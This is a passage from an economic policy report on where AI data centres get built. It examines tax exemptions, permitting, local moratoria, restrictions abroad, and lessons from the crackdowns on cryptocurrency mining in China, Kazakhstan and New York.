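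The regressions are better evidence than the cost scale, but they may still overstate the effect. Legislators sometimes pass an exemption because they already have a project in sight, as Virginia's did with Apple. A building that was coming anyway can then be counted as an effect of the exemption. The employment figures are also estimates, based partly on floor space. Bartik, in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates for many industries and concluded that typical incentives decide 2% to 25% of location choices. He also thought that most studies overestimated the effect.

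Unusually large incentives seem to have more influence. Upjohn Institute's *New study* looked at 50 clean-energy projects offered more than $300,000 per job and found that the offers changed many location decisions. Data-centre exemptions are also very large for the number of permanent jobs. A typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, according to JLARC's later report, *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). A figure of around 30% for data centres is therefore plausible, even though it is above Bartik's usual range.

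If Georgia's exemption brought in 30% of the activity, about $330 million of the $474 million the state gave up in fiscal 2025 went to companies that would have built there anyway. The state recovered about nine cents in tax for every dollar it gave up. JLARC's recent estimate for Virginia is 48 cents. If JLARC still assumes the exemption brings in 90% of the activity, using Georgia's 30% instead would cut the estimate to about 16 cents.

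A tax exemption can keep costing a state revenue after construction stops. In Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd recorded no construction impact from 2022 to 2024, but the state still gave up $252 million in tax revenue, presumably mostly on replacement equipment. From July 2026, Washington state no longer exempts replacement servers at existing data centres, according to Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026). This is less likely to drive companies away than taxing new sites, because they have already paid for the building and its grid connection, though they could still put their next servers in another state.

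Exemptions have also done little to steer data centres within a state. In Georgia, a company has to invest $250 million to qualify in a large county and only $25 million in one with fewer than 30,000 people, but most of the state's data centres are around Atlanta. JLARC found in 2019 that Virginia's exemption had not brought much growth to distressed areas.

Every company representative JLARC interviewed for the 2019 report said that the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the Carnegie model, in which losing state tax incentives costs about as much as a six-month delay. An exemption can settle the choice between two neighbouring states with equally fast grids, but it is worth too little to make up for a grid connection that takes a year longer. Justice and Shepherd add that an exemption probably won't get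 a state onto a company's shortlist, but a state without one may be dropped from it.

Several states are cutting back their tax breaks. Ohio's governor paused new applications in May 2026, and New Jersey's legislators moved in August to cancel $250 million in unused credits, according to The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*. Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, and the dispute held up the state budget for months. Legislators eventually kept the exemption until at least 2035 and introduced a temporary tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use.

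On Epoch's assumptions, Virginia's new tax would cost a one-gigawatt site about $77 million a year. Without the exemption, sales tax at 6% would add about $300 million a year to the cost of the site's servers, so companies kept roughly three-quarters of the benefit. The new tax is also capped at $600 million a year across the industry. Virginia's decision is therefore a weak test of whether data centres would leave if the exemption ended. A full repeal in a large market would be a better test, and Texas may provide one, since its governor has proposed ending the exemption there.

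A data centre that moves from Virginia to Ohio for tax reasons remains under the same federal law. State tax exemptions could matter for national safety rules mainly if they attracted data centres from other countries, and none of these evaluations measured that.

### Faster permits and grid connections

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, was meant to speed up construction across the country. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. The order directed agencies to exempt more projects from detailed environmental review, publish timetables for large ones, and offer federal land, including military sites. It also revoked President Biden's order of January 2025, which had attached security conditions to data centres on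 federal land.

Federal environmental review applies when a federal agency acts, such as by leasing land, funding a project or issuing a permit. A company that buys farmland from a private owner may need little from federal agencies for the data centre itself, but it does need the county or city to zone the land for industrial use and approve the building. State regulators oversee the local electricity company and issue most air-quality permits, including the one for the gas turbines in Abilene. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, report that the vast majority of American data-centre projects are on private land. The order could therefore have changed the location of few projects, though it may have helped with power lines and gas supply.

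On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a broader permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and makes it harder to challenge projects in court. It also limits states' power to object to projects over water quality or to delay certain interstate transmission lines, but leaves zoning decisions to state and local governments. In return, large data centres will have to pay for the infrastructure they need, so that households don't pay for it through their bills. The experts whom Liu and colleagues consulted expect the law to speed up transmission lines. This could eventually open up new sites, but lines take so long to build that even a much faster process would do little for data centres that companies want to open in 2028.

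Britain has tried to direct data centres to particular places. Its AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in January 2025, offer quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections. Unlike some special economic zones, they do not have their own laws. The zone in north-east England includes the 720-megawatt project in Northumberland. But the investment firm Blackstone announced that project in 2024, a year before the government designated the zone, so the zone cannot have caused the original choice of site. The zone could help get the project built sooner, but it had not done so by late 2026.

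The European Commission is offering money as well as speed. In February 2025, it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025, it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. These are better evidence of the subsidy's appeal than of where companies will build, because submitting an expression of interest takes little effort. The programme could influence location more than a British zone does, since the EU will choose among competing sites before it pays for them. But some of the winners might have built in the EU without the money.

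In South Korea, officials check whether the local grid can carry the load before a large user can sign a contract for power, and around Seoul it often can't. *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres* (Sean, 2026) cites government data on 736 data-centre projects that applied for the first technical review between August 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 522 were in the capital region. Officials judged that the grid could not supply 279 of them, and only ten passed the main review.

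In November 2026, the South Korean government published a draft decree that would exempt AI data centres outside the capital region from this review if they contract for 50 megawatts or less. The exemption is due to take effect on March 10, 2027, so it had not moved any projects by late 2026. It could well do so, because Sean cites an industry estimate that a year's delay costs about 11% of what a data centre costs to build.

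The limit is low, however. A site with a 50-megawatt contract could run about 33 megawatts of computing equipment if its cooling and other systems were as inefficient as the decree allows. Expansions count towards the total, so a company cannot build a large campus in small exempt stages. By Sean's calculation, the data centre the Korean conglomerate SK is building in Ulsan would draw about three times the limit. Projects like this would get priority in the review but would still have to pass it. Ulsan was also 71% complete when the decree came out, so any help it gets would reward a decision SK had already made. The decree is more likely to attract medium-sized data centres, which suit inference better than the largest training runs.

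### Local bans in the United States

Many towns and counties were stopping data centre construction while the federal government was trying to speed it up. They often used a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building new data centres, to gain time to write new rules. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) cites The Information's count of more than 300 temporary and permanent bans between 2023 and mid-2026. Most were in the Midwest and South, and local governments passed the vast majority in 2026.

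Liu and colleagues report that the monitoring project Data Center Watch counted at least 106 data centres blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. The planned investment in these projects, about $198 billion, would pay for roughly 4.5 gigawatts at Epoch's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. If the announced sums leave out some of the chips, the lost or delayed capacity would be larger. The count also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still open on their original sites. A developer who gives up on one county may build in the next, so nobody can tell how much of the 4.5 gigawatts has moved and how much has been lost without following each developer to its next project.

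A developer blocked by a local ban should usually be able to build elsewhere in the country. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 300 bans cover less than 1% of them. Many of the rest have no suitable land or power, but some badly want the tax revenue. JLARC found that data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with mature data-centre markets. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) estimates that a representative complex of three buildings would pay its local government about $28 million a year, even after tax reductions.

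A company facing a one-year moratorium has to choose between waiting and starting again elsewhere. If it has already secured a grid connection, it will probably wait, because at a new site it might have to join the back of the queue for a connection. Moratoria are therefore most likely to displace early-stage projects. They become harder to avoid as they spread, especially since most large AI data centres are near cities and need the same power lines.

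In the November 2026 elections, voters approved more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres, including at least 17 outright bans. New Democratic governors in at least nine states, among them Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, had campaigned on pausing construction or adding requirements such as renewable energy. Statewide restrictions would be much harder to avoid than a county ban. *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Virginia governor's plans for 2027 include requiring local approval for any data centre above 25 megawatts, even if it already has permission.

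Opponents of data centres mainly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution, and rarely mention AI safety. An exception is a March 2026 federal bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes it as a pause on all new large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment.

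The evidence for these complaints is mixed. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centres reduced average American electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Developers choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make a simple comparison between states misleading. The study therefore uses an instrumental-variables method to isolate data-centre growth unrelated to local electricity prices. It finds that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, probably because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. It estimates that capacity growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by about 6%.

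People worried about future bills may still be right. The study warns that supply shortages could reverse the effect. JLARC agreed that Virginia's data centres were paying their full share in 2024, but it expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040, before inflation. It found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building. It took the noise complaints seriously, because the constant low hum bothers some neighbours but doesn't break noise rules, which were written for parties and barking dogs.

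A developer can respond to all of these concerns without changing the AI it runs. It can pay for new power lines, use quieter cooling equipment or move the building away from houses. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer communities visible benefits such as roads, schools and hospital improvements. Local governments have leverage over data centres, but so far they have used it for local purposes. A county would also find it much harder to check whether an AI company had tested its models than whether a data centre met a noise limit.

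### Restrictions abroad

Restrictions in Europe and Asia have lasted longer than most American ones, so projects have had more time to move. Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for a year in 2019. In 2022, the Dutch government paused permits for the largest sites, then limited them to two areas in the north of the country. Meta gave up its plan for a huge data centre in Zeewolde the same year, after strong opposition. The restrictions affected where companies could build within the Netherlands. It is harder to say how many projects they pushed abroad, because the Dutch grid was also running out of capacity, and the long wait for a connection would have sent many companies elsewhere even without a ban.

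Ireland's grid operator has in effect refused new data-centre connections around Dublin since about 2022. Data centres' share of the country's electricity use still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, as companies with existing contracts kept adding servers to sites they already had. A halt on new connections can therefore take years to reduce growth, and it gives an advantage to companies that are already connected.

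Singapore is the clearest case of restrictions pushing data centres elsewhere. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when data centres were using about 7% of its electricity. It reopened applications in 2022 but awarded only about 80 megawatts in the first round, to four bidders with efficient designs. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had around 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024, it had more than a gigawatt built, under construction or planned.

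Johor was an easy substitute for Singapore because it had far more land and power and is close enough to serve Singapore's users with almost no extra delay. Companies could keep their offices and customers in Singapore and put the servers in Malaysia, where Singapore's inspectors have no authority. Dublin and Amsterdam have no neighbour quite like Johor. A company that cannot build in one of them might choose from a dozen other European cities, which makes any displacement harder to see.

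Even so, Singapore's pause probably explains only part of Johor's growth. The AI boom began in late 2022, after the pause had formally ended. Singapore had taken decades to build about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and could hardly have found room for another gigawatt in three years. Johor also attracted Chinese companies that wanted American chips outside China. The first developers most likely went to Johor because of the pause, and the power lines, contractors and experience they brought then made it attractive to others.

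Johor has since become more selective too. In 2024, the state set up a committee to review data-centre proposals, which rejected about 30% of them in its first months, largely because of concerns about water and electricity.

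## What happened when governments regulated cryptocurrency mining?

China banned cryptocurrency mining in mid-2021, when it had roughly half of the world's total. Unlike Singapore's pause, which applied only to new data centres, the ban covered existing operations, and the industry had to respond within weeks. Many miners moved to Kazakhstan or the United States, where some governments soon introduced restrictions of their own. Like AI, mining uses large buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so its history offers some evidence of how AI companies might react to strict rules.

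### Why mining can move easily

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments in a shared ledger without a central bank. Computers around the world compete to add each new batch of transactions by guessing numbers until one finds a number that works. The computers' owners, called miners, earn new bitcoins and fees when they win. They can mine almost anywhere because the machines are standard products and no customer needs to be nearby. Mining also requires so little data transfer that data-transfer laws appear to have had no effect on where miners set up.

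Miners care most about electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining companies that together had almost half the world's mining capacity. Electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs, and they paid a median of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half what Epoch AI assumes for an American AI data centre.

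Before the ban, some Chinese miners moved their machines twice a year to save on electricity. They spent the dry season in Xinjiang, which has coal power, and the rainy season in Sichuan, when hydropower there was cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

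### China's ban

The Chinese government announced its crackdown on May 21, 2021 and followed with concrete measures in early June. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's hashrate, the computing power devoted to mining, fell by 38% in June. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly the network adds to its ledger, so miners could not hide the drop by disguising their location. By late December, the hashrate had almost fully recovered.

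It is much harder to tell where the machines went. The table's figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group. The 2026 figures come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service that uses a different method.

| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
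| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |

China's share was falling well before the ban, although a change in the data may explain part of this. In early 2021, the Cambridge researchers added a mostly American mining pool to their sample. A pool combines the work of many miners and divides the income between them. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) pointed out that this addition could skew the result, and suggested that China's share just before the crackdown was between 50% and 60%. But Cambridge's estimate had already dropped to 65% by April 2020, before the American pool joined, so some of the decline was probably real, and the ban sped it up.

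The jump in the American share after the ban also exaggerates how much equipment moved. If China's 46% had vanished and no other country had added machines, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to 31%, because the total would have been smaller.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts American hashrate at 26 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in June 2021, 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of this growth probably came from new machines rather than machines moved from China, since the price of bitcoin roughly doubled between July and November. But American miners still found enough buildings and power to almost triple their capacity in seven months. In the Carnegie ranking, even the fastest country needs 22 months to get the first chips of a large AI data centre running.

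### How disguised addresses distorted the map

The Cambridge researchers got their data on miners' locations from mining pools. A miner's machines connect to the pool through an internet address, which usually reveals the machines' country. Each pool added up its hashrate by country and sent only the totals to Cambridge. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the participating pools had 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and that the researchers assumed the rest was spread across countries in the same proportions.

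A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network, which routes the connection through a server somewhere else. The Cambridge map showed almost no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 EH/s in September, more than a fifth of the world total. Nobody could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many Chinese miners had probably kept mining behind foreign addresses, and switched to Chinese ones as they became less worried about getting caught.

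The August map also put 4.7% of the world's hashrate in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. If the 30 EH/s had been running in China all along, the map placed about a quarter of the world's mining in the wrong country. The American and Kazakh shares for that month may therefore also be too high.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that VPNs normally distort the map of miners' locations only moderately, because using one slows the connection and costs the miner some revenue. It makes an exception for sudden shocks such as a ban, so the map was least reliable when governments most needed to know where miners were going.

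The sample described in the methodology ends in January 2022, so more recent shares come from other methods. Cambridge's 2025 survey put 75.4% of respondents' hashrate in the United States, but American companies were more likely to take part. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (Hashrate Index, 2026) explains that Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run. Using this method, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts the American share at 36.7%, followed by Russia with 17.2% and China with 12.2%. These are also rough estimates, and they come from a company that sells services to miners.

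If these estimates are about right, Chinese miners have at least as much hashrate now as before the ban. Their 12.2% share of the network comes to about 115 EH/s. The whole network peaked at 180 EH/s in May 2021, when a 60% share would have been 108 EH/s. Newer machines need much less electricity for the same hashrate, so the underground industry probably uses less power than the legal one did.

Miners in China have escaped detection by running small, scattered sites and using electricity from outside the main grid. Authorities were still raiding mines in Xinjiang in December 2025, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Philpot estimates that China's hashrate fell by 8% in the year to mid-2026 and attributes the drop to enforcement in Xinjiang.

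### Kazakhstan's power shortage

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with China, and its government wanted the miners China had banned. It had spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting the industry since 2019 and expected $1.5 billion in taxes over five years, as McGregor (2021) reports in *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*. But mining pushed up national electricity demand by 8% in 2021, when 1–2% was normal, and rolling blackouts began in July. In November, the mining company Xive announced that it was moving a site out of the south because of power shortages. By then, six months after China's ban, other miners were already leaving for Russia and the United States.

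Kazakhstan's government knew about only part of the industry. It estimated that illegal mines might be using twice as much electricity as registered ones. President Tokayev complained that the country received practically no financial return despite being second in the world for Bitcoin mining.

Registered miners were much easier to control. The state grid operator cut off their power from January 24 to 31, 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022). The government could therefore stop a legal mine without sending anyone to the site. The cutoff did not prevent a blackout on January 25, after a major power line failed. Even miners with politically powerful relatives lost grid access, according to bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city*.

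The government also began charging miners a fee of 1 tenge, about 0.23 US cents, per kilowatt-hour in January 2022. A year later, it introduced rates of 1 to 25 tenge, depending on the price the miner paid for electricity. PwC's *New package of amendments to the Tax Code* (2022) notes that miners without a working meter had to pay the top rate, which was more than 5 cents and could exceed the price of the electricity. This gave registered miners a good reason to maintain their meters, but the fee could have little effect on mines that officials didn't know existed.

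In February 2023, Kazakhstan adopted a law on digital assets that covers most stages of mining. Miners need a three-year licence, and the government keeps a register of their equipment. They must use an approved pool with servers in Kazakhstan, which reports income data to the tax authorities. Officials can inspect mines and suspend a licence for up to six months, but only a court can revoke one. Miners must also sell at least half of the coins they sell in the country through exchanges licensed in Astana's financial centre. KPMG (2023) adds that miners can buy electricity only within official quotas and from a limited number of sources, including renewable energy and imports.

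Kazakhstan's hashrate fell from 25 EH/s in January 2022 to 15 EH/s in mid-2026, while the world's grew about fivefold. Philpot blames electricity rationing, the forced sales and the crackdown on illegal mines. These restrictions probably contributed, because although low bitcoin prices have hurt miners everywhere, Kazakhstan lost 29% of its hashrate in the year to mid-2026 while the United States gained 7%.

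Kazakhstan's government has since tried to make regulation more attractive to miners. Under rules that took effect on July 28, 2026, large miners can get long-term electricity contracts at capped prices if they give part of their coins to a state reserve. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that each mine must have at least 150 megawatts of capacity at a single address. The total quota is 300 megawatts, enough for two such mines. Officials can monitor two large mines far more easily than hundreds of small ones, and the owners would lose their cheap power if they broke the rules.

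### New York's partial moratorium

New York state had 9.8% of American hashrate at the end of 2021, or nearly 4% of the world's. In November 2022, it introduced a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply mines directly. Legislators worried that miners would bring old power plants back into use. Mines that bought their electricity from the grid could still open or expand, and plants that had already applied for a permit were exempt.

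New York could enforce this rule easily because a power plant is hard to hide and can't legally run without an air permit. Enforcement against an existing plant was slower. In June 2022, state regulators refused to renew the permit of Greenidge, which mined bitcoin at its own gas plant on Seneca Lake. Greenidge kept mining while it challenged the decision.

It is unclear how the moratorium affected where miners went, because Cambridge's state-by-state figures stop before the law took effect. Miners who wanted to run their own gas plant could go to Pennsylvania, so the law may have helped New York meet its climate targets without much reducing mining nationwide.

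| Government | Main tools | What it could enforce | What it struggled to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National ban, raids | Closure of large, visible mines | Closure of small mines with hidden addresses or off-grid power |
| Kazakhstan | Grid access, licences, fees | Power limits and taxes for registered mines | The same rules for unregistered mines |
| New York | Air permits | A halt to new fossil-fuel plants for mining | Quick closure of an existing plant during an appeal |

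A government may also exempt itself from its own rules. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about 20% in a quarter. An analyst quoted by Philpot explains that the state does most of the mining there. Governments that own a share of an AI data centre could be similarly tempted to exempt it from safety rules.

### How far AI resembles mining

AI shares some of the features that made mining mobile, and training shares more of them than inference does.

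| Feature | Bitcoin mining | AI training | AI inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Standard machines | Advanced chips, often under export controls | Similar chips, though older ones can be enough |
| Nearby customers | Not needed | Not needed | Useful for products that must respond quickly |
| Data to carry | Very little | Large datasets, mostly before training starts | A steady flow of requests and replies |
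| Buildings | Simple | Advanced cooling and fast networks | Advanced cooling, reliable power |
| Effect of a power cut | Lost income | Delay to an expensive project | Users lose the service |
| Smallest useful site | One machine | Thousands of chips close together for a large model | A few chips for many models |

Electricity makes up only a somewhat smaller share of running costs for an AI data centre than for a mine, but the revenue each megawatt brings in differs much more. Bitcoin mining was using electricity at a rate of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to preliminary Cambridge research in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). That is an average of 21.7 gigawatts, or roughly 20 megawatts for each of the network's 1,066 or so exahashes per second.

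A 100-megawatt mine would therefore run at about 4.9 EH/s. At mid-2026 prices, it would earn around $160,000 a day and spend $108,000 of that on electricity. The 100-megawatt AI data centre in the Carnegie model earns about $6.5 million a day when it is new, roughly 40 times as much. So miners depend on cheap power far more than AI companies do.

AI companies would also lose far more from a power cut. A week without electricity, like the one in Kazakhstan, would cost the mine about $1.1 million in revenue, but the mine would save most of that on its power bill. The AI data centre would lose about $45 million. The threat of a power cut therefore gives a host more leverage over an AI company than over a miner. The host would also have stronger reasons not to cut the power, because customers would lose service and other companies might hesitate to invest there.

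If a country banned AI as China banned mining, operators could ship their chips abroad, subject to export controls. They would have to compete for the few sites with spare power. Meanwhile, the idle servers from a one-gigawatt site would cost their owner almost $100 million a week. Computing capacity seems very unlikely to recover within six months. The mining exodus is a better guide to where AI companies would build their next data centres, since they can still change those plans cheaply.

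Large AI training runs would also be harder to hide than mining. A miner can split 100 megawatts between hundreds of sheds without losing much, but the chips for a large training run have to sit close together. Inference is easier to spread out, so officials enforcing a ban on running a particular model could face the same problem as with China's mining ban: many small sites that they can't find.

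The disguised addresses also matter for rules about tenants, such as the American rule of November 2026. An operator in Malaysia that checked only where its customers connected from could easily miss a Chinese tenant using a VPN. It would have to check ownership records and payments instead.

China's ban forced miners to stop completely, whereas most proposed AI safety rules would only add costs or delays. Kazakhstan's fees are a closer comparison, but they coincided with blackouts and power cuts, so their effect can't be measured separately. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI company would leave a country because it was required, for example, to test its models.

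Kazakhstan's experience suggests that AI companies should be wary of moving somewhere just because its rules are light. The country went from welcoming miners to cutting off their power in less than a year. Miners could move their machines elsewhere fairly quickly, but an AI company that expects to use a data centre for twelve years has more to fear if the government changes its policy.

### From mines to AI data centres

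Miners have land with working power connections, which AI companies badly want. American mines make up 37% of the world total and use about 8 gigawatts, enough for eight of the largest AI data centres operating in early 2026. Because AI companies lose so much from a delay, a miner could make a lot of money by letting one use its connection.

Mining has become much less profitable. By December 2025, total costs exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners in one industry sample, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025). In November 2026, world hashrate was lower than a year earlier for the first time in five years, according to РБК Крипто's *В Glassnode сравнили тренд в майнинге с исходом из Китая*.

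Some conversions from mining to AI are well under way. In 2024, Core Scientific, a large American miner, agreed to convert several of its sites for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that also began in cryptocurrency mining. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, started by mining bitcoin with waste gas from oil wells. Philpot estimates that listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and related computing.

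In the preliminary Cambridge survey, only about 10% of miners had given any of their power to AI or similar computing. Of the rest, more than 40% were definitely exploring the idea. The small share of miners already doing so is consistent with the contracts if a few big companies signed most of them. Respondents named capital cost as the main obstacle, which is unsurprising given the price of AI chips. The Energy Mag adds that a mine may also lack the water, fibre connections or engineering design that an AI data centre needs.

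Converting mines to AI data centres may make electricity grids slightly less flexible. A mine can shut down almost instantly when power is scarce, which helps grid operators in emergencies, and an AI data centre usually can't. But miners in Cambridge's first survey reported cutting their use by only 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023, probably between 1% and 2% of what they consumed that year.

Where miners chose to build years ago now influences where AI can expand quickly. At the end of 2021, Georgia had 31% of American hashrate, and Texas and Kentucky had about 11% each. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggested that cheap electricity, available sites and favourable laws had attracted miners to these states. Remote mines are less likely to be converted to AI data centres, since AI developers mostly build near cities, but a mine close to Atlanta or Dallas could save developers years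 of waiting for a grid connection.

The same could happen abroad. Paraguay has about 44 EH/s of mining, mostly on cheap hydropower. At the network's average efficiency, that much mining would need around 0.9 gigawatts. Ethiopia has about half as much mining. Neither country is a major host of AI today, but both have connected enough power for a large AI data centre. Converting a tenth of Paraguay's mining capacity would require nearly $3 billion of computing hardware at Epoch's prices, so the country would need foreign investors as well as access to the chips.

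## Do strict rules drive AI computing away?

China's mining ban left miners little choice, but economists have studied for decades whether milder rules, which only add costs, also make companies move. Most of their evidence comes from polluting factories. Newer evidence suggests that some strict rules have even attracted data centres.

### The haven argument

Companies choose a place for its customers, workers, power supply or other advantages. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, they will give these up when complying with the local rules costs more than the advantages are worth. For a new plant:

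build elsewhere if the extra cost of the rules > the value of the location's advantages

A company with an existing plant would also have to pay to move it, so strict rules should affect new investment before they affect plants already running. If enough companies choose countries with light rules, those countries become regulatory havens.

When a polluter moves to escape a rule on a global pollutant such as carbon dioxide, the rule's purpose is defeated, because the emissions do just as much harm from the new site. AI safety rules have the same weakness, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if its developer trained it in another country.

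The economist Michael Porter argued, more optimistically, that strict rules can push companies to find cleaner and cheaper methods, which may save more than the rules cost. An AI data centre with unusually good security might likewise win customers who worry about theft.

### What happened to polluting industries

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the evidence and found that strict environmental rules affect where companies build, at least in the short run. The effects are small compared with general trends in production and occur mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Compliance is cheap for most companies. Even American paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1% of their turnover on it in 2005.

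Rules have a larger effect when a company can avoid them by moving a short distance. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe research on New York State, where counties under strict air-quality rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties between 1980 and 1990. An earlier study of whole American states found no systematic effect. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar wages, markets and transport, so a difference in rules can decide where a plant goes. The same probably applies to data centres. A strict county rule could push a project into the next county, while the same rule applied nationally might drive very little away.

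How easily an industry can move also matters. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the American industries with the highest pollution-control costs were also the least mobile. After accounting for this, they found that these costs increased imports in polluting industries that could move easily. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found, for example, that after the United States tightened its rules on lead, battery recycling shifted to Mexico, and babies born near the Mexican plants weighed less.

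Most of the recent research concerns the EU's emissions trading system, which requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system cut regulated manufacturers' emissions by 14–16% without a detectable fall in their activity. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) looked at 1,122 companies and found no sign that the system had pushed emissions out of Europe. But *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) found that when multinationals faced higher carbon prices in Europe, they invested less there and their African subsidiaries emitted more.

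*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. It pooled results from several countries and found no significant effect on trade or on emissions that companies shifted between their own sites, but it did find a significant effect on investment, which tended to go to places without carbon pricing. The effect was stronger in mobile industries and in those that needed less capital. This fits the haven argument, since a company can redirect its next investment more easily than it can move a plant. However, the investment result comes from only four studies. The European findings may also understate the effect of a rule without exemptions, because the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits in the early years.

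The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has estimated how large the effect on investment might be. Its study *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* covers 3,364 listed manufacturers in 24 countries between 1995 and 2008. On average, they held 27% of their assets abroad. A carbon tax of $55 a tonne, which would raise energy prices at home by about 20%, would increase that share by 2.6 percentage points. Companies did not bring assets back when energy became cheaper at home. A government that drives investment away may therefore not recover it by repealing the rule.

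AI companies can change their plans for a data centre far more easily than they can move a finished one. Safety rules are therefore unlikely to make them leave existing data centres, but could influence where they build new ones. The size of that influence depends on how much a rule costs them and whether building elsewhere would avoid it.

### A strict rule that brought data centres in

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) has the most direct evidence on how regulation affects where data centres are located. It covers laws that limit the transfer of personal data abroad. If companies simply avoided regulation, such laws should have reduced the number of data centres in the countries that passed them.

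The study covers 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. Kässi and Lehdonvirta used an AI model to rate each country's law from 0 (no restrictions) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). The United States scores 0, Japan 3, the EU 4 and China 6. By the end of 2024, 71 countries had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's. A human reviewer agreed with the model on all 20 laws in a random sample, but when the researchers reworded their instructions to the model, the ratings from the two most different versions matched in only 86% of cases.

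They then used an event study, which compares what happened before and after each country changed its law. Its basic equation is:

yearly change in data centres = country effect + year effect + β × (strict law in force) + error

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, as in the Minnesota study, and the year effect accounts for worldwide booms. The remaining term, β, is the number of extra data centres per year that followed a strict law. Countries that adopted a law early could distort the comparison, because the law may already have changed their growth. Kässi and Lehdonvirta therefore compared each country that adopted a strict law only with countries that had not yet adopted one or never did.

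| Group of countries | Extra data centres per year | Change from average before the law | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.68 | +21% | No |
| Consumer-oriented economies | 1.33 | +33% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Other economies | 0.08 | +3% | No |
| Higher total GDP | 1.05 | +22% | Only at the 10% level |
| Lower total GDP | 0.01 | Almost none before or after | No |

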